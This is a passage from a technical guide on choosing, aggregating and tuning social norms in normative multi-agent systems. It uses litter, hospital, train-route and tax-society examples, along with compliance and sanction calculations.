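*Building rankings encompassing multiple criteria to support qualitative decision-making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) also accounts for norms that demote values, and for degrees of promotion and demotion. The policymaker labels each norm's effect on each value, using labels such as high promotion, promotion, neutral, demotion or high demotion. Where several values share a rank, the method subtracts the number of high demotions from the number of high promotions and compares the results, using the weaker labels only to break ties. It discards any norm that ranks no higher than an imaginary norm labelled neutral for every value, then applies the 2020 procedure to the rest.

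"Normative Sociotechnical Systems" compares the three methods on hospital admissions, where the right to life ranks above austerity. The four candidate norms are to admit everybody, deny everybody, admit the young, and deny the elderly. Admitting everybody highly promotes the right to life and highly demotes austerity. Admitting the young promotes the right to life and demotes austerity less strongly, because few young people need a hospital. Denying everybody and denying the elderly both highly demote the right to life and highly promote austerity.

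The 2018 scoring method selects only the norm to admit the young, which leaves the elderly without a rule. That norm scores 0.6, against 0.5 for admitting everybody, because it demotes austerity less. The 2020 method does worse. It admits the young and denies the elderly, because each of these norms promotes some value and the method ignores the values they demote. The graded method admits everybody.

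Serramia and colleagues regard that as the right answer, and most people would agree, but they built the example themselves, and the scoring method fails because they rate the norm to admit the young at 0.7 for the right to life. With any rating below 0.6, the scoring method would also admit everybody. The graded method gets its answer by considering austerity only when norms tie on the right to life. It would reject a norm that slightly demoted the right to life, however much money the norm saved. A hospital with too few beds could follow that principle only if the policymaker added a budget or a limit on beds as a constraint.

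*Value-aligned AI* argues that labels are easier to provide than numbers and that numerical degrees can bias the selection. This is plausible, but Serramia and colleagues support it with reasoning rather than trials on policymakers. The choice of labels can also affect the selection as much as the choice of numbers. In the litter example, with civility ranked first, a policymaker might label the duty to clean up all litter in sight as highly promoting civility and the narrower duty as merely promoting it. The graded method then selects the wider duty, however long the cleaning takes. If both duties have the same label for civility, the method compares them on timeliness and selects the narrower duty if the wider one has a stronger label for demoting timeliness.

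A policymaker can run both the additive and graded methods. When their results differ, as they may over litter, the policymaker can ask the people who will live under the norm about the trade-off, in this case whether a little more civility is worth stopping for every piece of litter in sight.

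## Decide whose values count and who may enact norms

The scoring methods all take the society's value system as given. In the litter example, reversing the ranking of values changed the selected norm. Somebody therefore has to find out what people value, combine their answers when they disagree, and have the authority to act on the result.

In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) call the first part of this work value inference, which means identifying the relevant values, estimating how each person ranks them, and aggregating those individual value systems into one for the society.

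### Ask people, or learn from their choices

A survey can reach people who would never attend a meeting, but its questions are often more general than the norm at issue, as with the question about religion in the European Values Study. Answers also omit people's reasons. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that people who put career before relationships give the same answer whether they are ambitious or under social pressure. Open-ended questions invite slogans such as "Family Values", which may express a considered view on child welfare or only loyalty to a political side.

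Edelman and colleagues prefer Moral Graph Elicitation, which one of them, Oliver Klingefjord, helped develop. A language model interviews participants about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some participants first wanted to cite the Bible but came to focus on whether she could consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one such value to another, and an algorithm uses these judgements to find the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win. It is still unclear whether the method would work for larger and more diverse populations.

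A policymaker can also infer people's values from their choices. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) used data from 388 Swiss train travellers, who had each chosen between two routes nine times (3,492 choices in total). The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and interval between trains. They assumed that the values guiding these choices were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

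Their method learns a score for how well each route serves each value, and assumes these scores are the same for everybody. It also learns how much weight each group of travellers gives each value. An algorithm assigns each traveller to the group whose weights best predict that person's choices, adjusts each group's weights to fit its members, and repeats. The aim is to predict as many choices as possible without creating groups with nearly the same weights.

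With one set of weights for everybody, the method matched 80.7% of an average traveller's choices. With three groups, it matched 84.5%:

| Group | Average number of travellers | Largest weights | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | Comfort 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | Time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | Cost 0.89 | 81.6% |

The groups are plausible, since business travellers make up 23% of the time group but 9% of the whole sample, and the cost group has below-average incomes. The gain of about four percentage points understates the difference for the cost group. The single value system puts almost all its weight on comfort and none on cost, so a railway that adopted it would ignore what matters most to its most price-conscious passengers.

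The label "comfort" may also cover more than comfort. In 28% of cases, one route had fewer changes but the other had shorter intervals, and the model could rate either as more comfortable, depending on which fitted the travellers' decisions. A model that ignored the three values matched over 96% of choices, so weighted sums of those values miss part of how people choose. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also had to judge how many groups to use. Two groups scored best on the method's own measure, but they chose three because two matched hardly more choices than one.

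Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to sequences of actions. They simulated 15 agents who balance professional firefighting practice against saving lives at all costs, and 28 who balance reaching a destination by car against safety and comfort. The algorithm learns from the agents' answers about which of two action sequences is better overall and which is better for each value. On comparisons not used for training, it matched 96.8% of preferences in the first society and 90.8% in the second, compared with 92.2% and 89.0% for an earlier method. The researchers can check the answers against the simulated agents' true weights, but real people are less consistent.

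Both studies assume that members largely agree on what each value means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues concede in the 2025 paper that this may not hold in multicultural societies. Both studies also keep a separate value system for each group. A route planner can give each group different advice, but a litter rule applies to everyone, so the policymaker still has to combine the value systems.

### Combine value systems into one

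Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, treat aggregation as an optimisation problem called ℓp-regression, which looks for the value system closest to everybody's. Suppose there are two values and member i gives civility a weight wᵢ and timeliness the rest, 1 − wᵢ. The consensus weight w is the one that minimises

sum over members of |wᵢ − w|ᵖ.

The number p determines how much large disagreements count. When p is 1, the consensus is the median, so if there are only two groups, the consensus weights are those of the larger group. When p is 2, the consensus is the mean. As p grows, the largest disagreement dominates, and the consensus approaches the midpoint between the two extremes, however few people hold either of them.

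Suppose 55% of members give civility a weight of 2/3 and the other 45% give it 1/3. The consensus weight is 0.67 when p is 1, about 0.52 when p is 2, and close to 0.50 when p is very large.

Lera-Leri and colleagues interpret this range as running from maximum utility to maximum fairness. In *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) confirm experimentally that the consensus depends on which ethical principle the decision-maker chooses, so the decision-maker has to make that choice before the method can produce an answer. *Finding our common moral values* (2025) recommends choosing an aggregation method to suit the problem.

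### A society split 55 to 45

Different ways of combining the same value systems can lead to different norms. Suppose 55% of members rank civility above timeliness and 45% do the reverse. Everyone gives their first value a relevance of 2 and their second a relevance of 1. The candidate norms are the three earlier litter norms and a ban on kicking litter aside, which is compatible with either duty to clean.

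| Norm system | Score for the civility group (55%) | Score for the timeliness group (45%) | Average over all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permission to kick litter aside | −1 | 1 | −0.10 |
| Duty to clean litter in one's way | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.105 |
| Duty to clean all litter in sight | 0 | −1.5 | −0.675 |
| Ban on kicking | 1 | −1 | 0.10 |
| Ban on kicking and duty to clean litter in one's way | 1.3 | −1.6 | −0.005 |
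| Ban on kicking and duty to clean all litter in sight | 1 | −2.5 | −0.575 |

Majority ranking uses only the larger group's scores, so it selects the ban together with the duty to clean litter in one's way. Proportional weighting counts each group's scores according to its size and selects the ban alone. Protecting the worst-off means choosing the option whose lowest group score is highest. That option is to enact no norm, because every other option gives at least one group a negative score.

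The size of the majority matters only under proportional weights. With these weights, the policymaker selects the ban alone when between half and two-thirds of members rank civility first, and adds the duty when more than two-thirds do. Under majority ranking, the policymaker adds the duty as soon as more than half rank civility first. Under the worst-off rule, the policymaker selects no norm as long as both groups exist. With ℓp-regression, the policymaker selects the duty only if p is below about 1.3.

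Majority ranking would give the timeliness group no influence even if it made up 49% of the society. Proportional weights let people gain influence by exaggerating. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) shows that averaging people's weights is the same as maximising their average utility, but this relies on honest answers. If everyone in the civility group claimed to care about nothing else, the average weight on civility would rise from 0.52 to 0.70, enough to bring back the duty. As an alternative, the paper mentions strategy-proof rules, which remove the incentive to lie.

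Which norm the worst-off rule selects depends on what happens without a norm. The table gives "no norm" a score of zero for both groups, but if people kick litter aside whenever nothing forbids it, having no norm is as bad for the civility group as permitting the kicking. The rule then selects the duty to clean litter in one's way, whose lowest score is −0.6.

Other rules compromise between average welfare and the welfare of the worst-off. *Operational Research* (2023) describes alpha fairness, in which a parameter α sets the importance of fairness. The rule maximises total utility when α is 0 and protects the worst-off when α is infinite. When α is 1, it maximises the sum of the logarithms of people's scores, so every score must be positive. If we add 3 to every score in the table to achieve this, having no norm comes out best. If we add 100, the ban does, so the constant affects the outcome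 even though a policymaker could easily mistake it for a technical detail.

None of these rules gives more weight to people with more at stake. Someone who never encounters litter counts as much as someone who sweeps the street, and in the survey case, couples hoping to adopt counted no more than anyone else. A policymaker who thinks some protections should not depend on numbers can fix the relevant norms before the selection begins.

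In *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Woodgate (2025) distinguishes disagreements about facts, preferences and what is morally valuable. Disagreements about facts should not go to a vote. If the timeliness group opposes the duty because it thinks cleaning takes ten minutes, the policymaker should time the task before weighing anyone's values.

### Let people negotiate the norms

The parties can bargain over the norms directly instead of aggregating values and then selecting norms. In *Nova*, Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues (2021) built a software agent that does this. The agent represents its side's requirements as values, such as patient safety, privacy or national security. It proposes changes to a draft set of norms to promote those values, using revision rules and a formal description of how concepts in the domain relate.

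In an experiment, people negotiated against either this agent or one with a simpler baseline strategy. The value-based agent reached better agreements faster, and participants found it more collaborative and transparent, although these perceived differences were large only in some settings. This suggests that reasoning about values helps a negotiator find acceptable trade-offs, but it does not show that the resulting norms would be fair to people who were not represented.

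Negotiation lets people defend a value they refuse to trade, whereas averaging assumes that enough of one value can always make up for a loss of another. But one party with such a value can block every agreement. People remain responsible for the result even when software negotiates. *Value engineering for autonomous agents* describes agents negotiating over norms as a form of value aggregation, but argues that a human team always decides which values to encode and what they mean.

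### A central policymaker or self-governing peers

These methods do not settle who may choose between them. *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, by De Vos, Fornara and colleagues, reports on a week-long meeting of 36 researchers at Schloss Dagstuhl, Germany, in June and July 2025. One working group listed "Who decides what the relevant values are?" among its important questions but did not answer it.

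The main argument for a central policymaker is that private agreements can harm third parties. Two neighbours might agree to kick their litter onto a third neighbour's path. A policymaker can consider all three, and the third neighbour knows whom to hold responsible for the rule. If a norm emerges from thousands of separate dealings, there may be nobody who chose it and can explain it. Woodgate also warns that exploitative norms may emerge when agents act only in their own interest.

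Defenders of self-government can reply that peers need not be selfish. Woodgate and colleagues built learning agents that give priority to whoever is worst off. In simulated berry harvesting, societies of these agents had greater fairness and welfare, and developed more cooperative norms, than societies of agents without this priority. But the researchers designed how the agents made decisions, which a policymaker in an open society cannot do.

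Singh's model of peer governance is a more direct alternative, because participants who administer their own norms do not need an outsider to rank their values. Woodgate adds that building a single moral doctrine into a system may impose that doctrine on people who reasonably reject it, and that a central authority is not feasible everywhere. A Dagstuhl working group argued that a system that must adapt to new participants and technologies needs fairly loose governance, and suggested steering the forces that drive the system.

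Another objection is that optimisation can hide political choices in technical parameters. At Dagstuhl, the philosopher Judith Simon argued that developers cannot remove bias against every possible group, so they must make ethical and political choices about which harms to prevent. Selecting norms also requires such choices. In the litter example, setting p to 1.2 or 1.5 determines whether the 45% who put timeliness first have to pick up litter, even though the choice looks like a matter for engineers.

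A defender of central selection can reply that others can at least inspect a written setting, change it and run the program again. Bargaining between peers also favours some people, such as those who can wait longer, and leaves no number to check. This is a good reply if the policymaker publishes the settings, but being able to inspect them doesn't give people the power to change what the policymaker enacts.

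De Vos and her co-workers have built a system that combines the two approaches. Participants can formally request changes to the norms, but whoever approves requests has the final say. If a request is approved, the program works out how to revise the norms.

Who should enact a norm depends on whom it affects and whether they can leave. If a norm affects only the parties negotiating it, and they can leave, they have a strong claim to set it themselves, as when two laboratories share equipment. A norm that binds outsiders, or people who cannot leave, needs a decision-maker whom those people can question and can either overrule or replace.

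### The policymaker's own incentives

Accountability matters partly because policymakers have interests of their own. Edelman and colleagues argue that an AI system perfectly aligned with its operator's intentions can still cause harm if the operator's goals conflict with other people's. They therefore want to align institutions and AI systems together, which they call full-stack alignment. In their example, a social media user wants meaningful connection, but more of that goal is lost at each step as the recommendation system measures engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue.

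A platform that selects norms could fail in the same way. Suppose the owner lists connection as the top value but rates each action by how long it keeps people on the site. The program would correctly find the highest-scoring norms, and those norms would keep users scrolling. Improving the program would not help, because the fault is in the owner's ratings.

Edelman and colleagues also worry that democratic institutions respond too slowly. They imagine a company using AI to obtain permits for a project that displaces many people before those people can react. Automated representatives could respond in time by using constituents' past preferences to predict what they would approve, but Edelman and colleagues object that this approach lacks accountability and relies on people's views staying the same. They instead propose representatives that use structured models of people's values and produce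 justifications that others can audit, though they acknowledge that such models are still mostly theoretical.

### What to publish

A policymaker who selects norms for other people should publish enough for them to reproduce the choice and argue with it:

- the candidate norms, including those rejected before the calculation, with the reason for each rejection and each recorded conflict
- how people's values were obtained, with the questions, the number and type of people who answered, and the affected groups who are missing
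- the definition of each value and the judgements or ratings of each action, with the name of whoever supplied them
- the rule for combining value systems and every numerical setting, with the reason for each
- the scores of the selected norms and the closest alternatives, overall and for each group
- the norms that other reasonable rules and settings would have selected
- who made the decision and under what authority, who hears objections, and by when that person must reply

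The policymaker should also explain the decision in ordinary language. Woodgate argues that people need to know the reasons for a decision to evaluate it, and few residents will work out the reasons from a table of scores.

The notice for the litter rule could state that 55% of respondents ranked civility first, that the policymaker used majority ranking, and that proportional weights would have led to the ban on kicking without the duty to clean. A resident who objects to the duty could then challenge the use of majority ranking rather than the survey figures.

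## Set fines, rates and other levels by simulation

A policymaker often knows what kinds of norm a society needs but not how strict to make them. For example, a government may decide to tax wealth, pay the money back to citizens and fine tax evaders, but it still has to choose the rates, the payments and the fine. These levels depend on each other, since a fine achieves nothing if nobody catches evaders. Scoring each norm separately doesn't account for this, so the policymaker needs to try whole combinations in a simulated society and compare the results.

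### Values as preferences over states

Comparing simulation results requires a way to score states of the society. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, define a value as a preference over states, whereas Serramia and colleagues define it through judgements of actions. For a given agent and value, Prf(s, s′) is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how much the agent prefers state s′ to state s. For example, someone who values equality between men and women prefers a state in which both earn the same.

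Norms matter because they change which states actions lead to. If a worker with savings of x receives a salary, the new total is x + salary in a society without taxes and x + 0.8 · salary in one with a 20% tax. To find how well a norm aligns with a value, Sierra and colleagues take all the paths (sequences of steps) that the society could follow under the norm and average the preference over every step:

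alignment = (sum of Prf(state before, state after) over all steps of all paths) / (total number of steps).

There are usually too many paths to list, so a computer samples some at random. A norm is aligned with the value if the result is positive, meaning the norm tends to lead to preferred states.

An average of changes can hide how good the states are. If the preference between two states is the difference between their scores, the intermediate scores cancel out, and a norm gets zero whether it keeps a good state good or a bad state bad. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) gives an example with a self-driving car. A norm to always drive slowly keeps the car safe and scores 0 for safety, while a norm to drive fast when it is safe can lead to accidents and scores about −0.22. The order is right, but the zero does not show that the first car is always safe. *Value-Alignment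 Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2020) avoids this problem for equality by scoring the state reached at each step, regardless of what came before it.

Sierra and colleagues try their model on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other player gets nothing. The players play ten rounds under one of three norms: no tax, a flat tax of one third, or an incremental tax that takes nothing from a gain of 3, 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9.

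The best norm depends on what "equality" means. If it means a small relative gap between the players' total gains, the incremental tax is best whenever one player always makes the same choice and the other chooses at random. The flat tax is no better than no tax, because taking a third from both players leaves the relative gap unchanged. Sierra and colleagues also include an agent who cares only about personal gain. If that agent always cooperates, no tax is best and the incremental tax is worst.

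These simulated players do not respond to the taxes, but real players might. Under the incremental tax, each player keeps 3 whether both cooperate or both defect, so the tax removes the reward for cooperating.

### A tax society with 200 agents

In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2021) set levels by simulation. The designer writes parametric norms, which leave some numbers open, such as a parking rule with no fine specified yet. The designer also writes an alignment function that scores how well the society upholds a value. A program then searches for the numbers that give the highest average score over many simulated runs.

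Their example is a society of 200 agents who start with random amounts of wealth between 0 and 100. At every step, the program ranks the agents by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40. Four norms govern what happens next:

- **Tax (n₁):** the share of their wealth that members of each group pay into a common fund.
- **Redistribution (n₂):** the share of the fund that each group receives and divides equally among its members. The five shares must add up to 100%.
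- **Detection (n₃):** the probability of catching an evader at each step. Montes and Sierra cap it at 50% because enforcement is difficult.
- **Fine (n₄):** the extra amount that an evader pays on top of the evaded tax when caught.

Ten agents are evaders, who pay only when the authorities catch them. The fund earns a 5% return before the government pays it out, and nobody can go into debt.

The norms contain twelve open numbers. Trying ten levels of each could take up to a trillion combinations, so Montes and Sierra use a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022), a longer journal version of the study, gives the settings. The program starts with 100 random norm systems and runs 500 ten-step simulations of each. It then blends the numbers of high-scoring pairs to make new norm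 systems, keeps the best five from the previous round, and repeats. The search needs only the scores, not a formula for how each tax rate affects them.

Montes and Sierra score only the final state of each run, using two functions:

- equality = 1 − 2 · (Gini index)
- fairness = 2 · (proportion of evaders in the poorest group) − 1

The Gini index is a standard measure of inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one person has everything. The search found these levels:

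| | Tuned for equality | Tuned for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, poorest to richest group | 20%, 29%, 26%, 35%, 27% | 1%, 30%, 37%, 72%, 66% |
| Shares of the fund, poorest to richest group | 20%, 22%, 19%, 26%, 13% | 2%, 23%, 42%, 24%, 9% |
| Chance of catching an evader | 44% | 45% |
| Fine | 61% | 56% |
| Alignment with the chosen value | 0.95 | 0.93 |

An equality score of 0.95 corresponds to an average Gini index of only 0.025. The norms achieve this by taking a similar proportion of everyone's wealth and giving each group a roughly similar amount back.

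A fairness score of 0.93 means that about 96% of evaders end up in the poorest group. Under these norms, hardly any money enters or leaves that group, so evaders who fall into it stay there. The government taxes the two richest groups heavily and gives the largest share to the middle group.

The search stops once it finds a norm system that scores above 0.9. Both results pass that threshold, so they are good solutions but not necessarily the best ones, though Montes and Sierra call these levels optimal. Another run could return different tax rates with a similar score.

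### How much each norm contributes

A high alignment score does not show which norms produced it, so Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value to divide the score among the individual norms. In game theory, the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members.

To remove a norm, they set its numbers to a baseline that leaves everyone's wealth unchanged when all four norms are at that baseline. The baseline has no tax, no detection, no fine and equal shares of the fund for all groups. The Shapley value of norm nᵢ is then

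φᵢ = sum over sets N′ without nᵢ of [ |N′|! · (|N| − |N′| − 1)! / |N|! ] · [ alignment(N′ with nᵢ) − alignment(N′) ],

where |N| is the total number of norms and |N′| is the number in the smaller set. This is equivalent to adding the norms one at a time, noting how much the alignment changes when nᵢ arrives, and averaging over every possible order. Four norms have 24 orders, but the program only needs the alignments of 16 different sets.

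| Norm | Shapley value for equality | Shapley value for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax (n₁) | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Redistribution (n₂) | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Detection (n₃) | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Fine (n₄) | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Sum | 0.62 | 1.51 |

The values should add up to the improvement over having no regulation, and they do. Wealth spread evenly between 0 and 100 has a Gini index of about 1/3, so equality starts at about 0.33. It rises by 0.95 − 0.33 = 0.62, which matches the sum. About a fifth of evaders start in the poorest group by chance, so fairness starts at about 2 · 0.2 − 1 = −0.6. It rises by about 1.53, close to the 1.51 in the table. The small difference comes from rounding and random sampling.

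A rough calculation suggests that the wealth gap shrinks mainly when the government pays the tax money back. If the five groups start with average wealth of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and nobody evades tax, collecting the first round of taxes lowers the Gini index between the groups only from 0.32 to 0.31, because the rates are similar for everybody. Paying the money back then lowers it to 0.21. Montes and Sierra suggest instead that the gap shrinks when the government collects the tax, which would explain why redistribution appears to contribute almost nothing to equality.

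The redistribution norm has a Shapley value of only 0.03 because "removing" it in the baseline still pays every group an equal share. The value therefore measures only how much better the chosen shares are than equal ones. A policymaker who read it as evidence against redistribution and kept the money would lose most of the gain in equality.

The Shapley value also divides credit between norms that depend on each other. The fine's credit for fairness is 0.41, almost as much as detection's. The government could not get that from the fine alone, because a fine has no effect when the chance of detection is zero.

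### Whether one norm system can serve both values

Montes and Sierra call a set of values compatible to degree d under a norm system if the system's alignment with every value in the set is at least d. They test this by scoring each norm system on the value it was not tuned for. The norms tuned for equality score −0.28 on fairness, because only about 36% of evaders end up in the poorest group and some become richer than most law-abiding agents. The norms tuned for fairness score 0.60 on equality, which corresponds to a Gini index of 0.2.

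From these scores, they conclude that pursuing equality harms fairness, while pursuing fairness helps equality somewhat. But compared with the society without regulation, each set of norms helps the other value by a similar amount. The equality norms raise fairness by 0.32, from about −0.6 to −0.28, and the fairness norms raise equality by 0.27, from about 0.33 to 0.60. A negative fairness score means only that fewer than half of the evaders are in the poorest group, so the policymaker should compare cross-scores with the baseline as well as with zero.

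### When a proxy misses the point

Both alignment functions are proxies, measurable stand-ins for a value. The fairness function measures only where evaders end up. The norms tuned for it score 0.93, but they also make many law-abiding agents poorer, and most of them finish in the lower half of the original wealth range. Few people would call this tax system fair. Equality improves as a side effect because the wealth distribution narrows.

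The search optimised the function it was given, but that function does not measure what honest taxpayers lose or whether a punishment is proportionate to the tax evaded. It also gives no fairness score to a society without evaders, because the proportion of evaders who are in the poorest group is then undefined.

The simulation could not find such a policy anyway, because its evaders keep evading however large the fine is. Fines in the simulation only move money, so the chosen figure of 56% is not evidence of what would deter real people. Other simulators, including the AI Economist (reviewed in *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator*, 2025) and *ADAGE* (2025), let taxpayers adapt to the rates.

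The equality function is also limited because it uses the Gini index, which depends on relative wealth. A society in which everybody has 1 therefore scores as well as one in which everybody has 100.

The designer has to choose these functions because the meaning of a value depends on the setting. Montes and Sierra note that equality could mean redistributing wealth in tax policy and sharing chores evenly at home. The method in the slides for Sierra's 2025 conference talk, *Machines that now what matters*, ends with an instruction to return to the norms and repeat the process after examining the Shapley values and compatibility. The policymaker should also revise the proxy at that point, for example by subtracting points when law-abiding agents lose wealth. Looking at the whole simulated society helps, since a plot of everyone's final wealth revealed the harm to law-abiding agents.

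### Tune the levels for several values at once

In the 2022 study, Montes and Sierra search for norms that serve both equality and fairness. One method multiplies the two scores and makes the product negative if both are negative. Another maximises the lower of the two average alignments, so it finds the norms with the highest degree of compatibility.

| Target of the search | Equality | Fairness | Chance of catching an evader | Fine |
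|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality alone | 0.95 | −0.28 | 44% | 61% |
| Fairness alone | 0.60 | 0.93 | 45% | 56% |
| Product of the two scores | 0.71 | 0.88 | 31% | 77% |
| The lower of the two alignments | 0.74 | 0.74 | 45% | 85% |

Both combined searches find better compromises than tuning for one value. Compared with the norms for fairness alone, the product method scores 0.05 lower on fairness and 0.11 higher on equality, and it relies more on fines, which affect only evaders. The method that maximises the lower of the two alignment scores has the largest fine in the table, but it scores lower on fairness than the product method, which has a smaller fine and catches fewer evaders. Harsher punishment therefore does not guarantee a higher score, even on this narrow measure of fairness.

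In the sample run that Montes and Sierra show, the norms with balanced scores of 0.74 split the society into two classes, one with wealth above 50 and one below. All the evaders are in the poorer class, along with many agents who paid their taxes. A policymaker who saw only the two scores would not know this.

When two scores are multiplied and one is negative, raising the other lowers the product. With fairness at −0.2, for example, raising equality from 0.2 to 0.9 lowers the product from −0.04 to −0.18, so the program ranks the improved norm system lower. This does not affect the final result, where both scores are positive, but it could push the search away from useful norm systems early on.

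The Shapley values for the product method are 0.00 for the tax, 0.27 for redistribution, 0.25 for detection and 0.31 for the fine. They add up to 0.83, but the paper gives 0.88, so at least one published figure must be wrong. The tax could still affect alignment despite its value of zero, because it may help in some combinations of norms and do harm in others. Montes and Sierra find that adding a norm to this system sometimes lowers the alignment.

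*Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) uses the same tax society. Its program keeps every norm system that no other system beats on all values, and simulated citizens vote on which of these to adopt. With two values, the winning system scores 0.80 for fairness and 0.86 for equality. Riad and colleagues conclude that this improves on the norms Montes and Sierra tuned for one value at a time.

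The comparison is unfair because the winning system exceeds the stated limits. It catches evaders 92% of the time, although the limit is 50%, and its shares of the fund add up to about 276% instead of 100%. Unless the program rescales those shares, the government pays out far more than it has. The improvement may come from exceeding these limits rather than from a better search.

Riad and colleagues also run a version with five values, adding the richest group's share of wealth, the fourth group's gains from the fund, and a low tax rate for the poorest group. The winning system scores 0.80 for fairness and 0.76 for equality but taxes the poorest group at 71%, the highest rate of all. The voting rule may explain this. As described, each citizen picks a norm at random to care about and favours the option with the highest number for it, so a citizen who cares about taxes votes to pay more. A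 program can produce options for five values at once, but this vote is not evidence of what citizens would want.

### Test the levels before enacting them

The chosen levels can depend on when the program measures the outcome. Sierra and colleagues average over every step of a run, while Montes and Sierra score only the last step and ignore any earlier hardship. Either choice can be reasonable, but mixing them causes errors. In *Metric Aggregation Divergence*, Zhang, Nie and Zhao (2026) study programs that calculate the same outcome one way when searching for policies and another way when comparing the finalists. In a simulated ecosystem, such inconsistencies led to the wrong policy in 83% of 300 runs. In a replication of the structure of a published epidemic policy tool, two stages disagreed on the best policy in 64.2% of 500 runs.

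Running more simulations does not fix this, because the disagreement comes from the definitions, not from random noise. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the same code to calculate the outcome at every stage, which added about 3% to the running time. The problem largely disappears when an outcome moves steadily in one direction, because the measures then tend to rank policies in the same order.

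The best levels may also depend on assumptions about the society. Munson, Dey and Mak (2026), in *Environmental policy in the context of complex systems*, write the best policy as x*(θ), where θ stands for conditions that the policymaker may not know exactly. They first test whether the best policy changes with θ, and search more thoroughly if it does. To limit the number of slow simulations, they train a statistical model to predict the results of policies they have not tried. They also warn against basing policy on a single simulation.

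The policymaker can use the paper's formula to maximise something other than the average result, such as the level that all but the worst 5% of outcomes exceed. This would suit a government that worries more about a disastrous outcome than about a slightly lower average.

In the tax society, Montes and Sierra set the number of evaders arbitrarily at ten, and they expect the best norms to depend on who makes up the society. A policymaker could repeat the search with 5, 20 and 40 evaders to see whether the tax rates change. Beyond 40, the fairness function needs revising because the poorest group has only 40 places. With 80 evaders, at most half can be in that group, so even the harshest norms could not score above zero.

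## Check that agents will comply, and enforce the norms

Montes and Sierra programmed the evaders in the tax society to keep evading however large the fine was. Real taxpayers, and many software agents, weigh what they might lose. Before enacting a norm, the policymaker should therefore work out who would gain by breaking it and what would stop them.

### The compliance calculation

A self-interested agent obeys a norm if the punishment it expects for a violation is at least as large as the gain. If g is the gain, p is the chance of detection and s is the sanction, the agent complies when

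p · s ≥ g.

Suppose a driver saves 10 by parking without paying, and wardens catch one offender in four. To deter the driver, the fine must be at least 10/0.25 = 40. With a fine of 30, the driver expects to lose only 7.50 and keeps parking without paying. The city could also deter the driver with a fine of 20 if wardens caught half of all offenders.

*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes a design by Fagundes and others in which a software agent explicitly compares the expected results of obeying and violating a norm, given the sanction and the chance of detection.

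Wardens may also fine drivers who have paid. If they mistakenly fine an obedient driver with probability q, that driver loses q · s in fines on average, and the condition becomes (p − q) · s ≥ g.

| Chance of fining an offender | Chance of fining an obedient driver | Smallest fine that deters | Average cost of mistakes to an obedient driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 40 | 0 |
| 25% | 5% | 50 | 2.50 |
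| 25% | 15% | 100 | 15 |
| 25% | 25% | none | – |

Fining an obedient driver by mistake weakens deterrence as much as missing an offender does. If wardens fine 15% of obedient drivers, a fine large enough to deter cheating costs obedient drivers more on average than the 10 they could save by cheating, and they may avoid the street altogether.

A policymaker can't always raise the sanction either. Alechina, Halpern, Kash and Logan point out that fines may be impossible to collect where agents can leave and return under another identity. If a marketplace holds a deposit of 25 from each seller and can take nothing more, it has to catch at least 40% of violations to deter those worth 10 to a seller.

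### Norms that change the game

The gain from violating a norm often depends on what others do. Suppose a factory gains 10 by dumping its waste when its rivals treat theirs, but 20 when they dump too, because treating its waste would then also lose it customers. With a 25% chance of detection and a fine of 60, the expected punishment is 15, which is enough to deter the factory only if its rivals treat their waste.

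Each of these outcomes is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The fine has to exceed 80 before universal obedience is the only equilibrium. A policymaker who tested the fine of 60 on one factory in an obedient industry would wrongly conclude that it was high enough.

Bulling and Dastani generalise this kind of check in *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*. Mechanism design is the part of economics that designs rules so that self-interested people produce a chosen outcome. Bulling and Dastani add two sets of rules to a model of the society, one for norms and one for sanctions. Under one rule, parking without paying counts as a violation, and another rule attaches a €50 fine to that violation. The fine becomes a fact about the resulting state, and since agents have preferences over such facts, the fine can change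 what they want to do.

The policymaker specifies the desired behaviour for each combination of preferences the agents might have. The norms implement that behaviour if, for each combination, every Nash equilibrium of the changed game produces it.

In Bulling and Dastani's example, two players each show heads or tails. If they show different sides, two facts, m₁ and m₂, both become true. Both players want this outcome, but the policymaker wants to prevent it, so a norm makes it a violation and the sanction makes m₁ false again.

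| Players' choices | Payoffs without the norm | Payoffs with the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Same side | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Different sides | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

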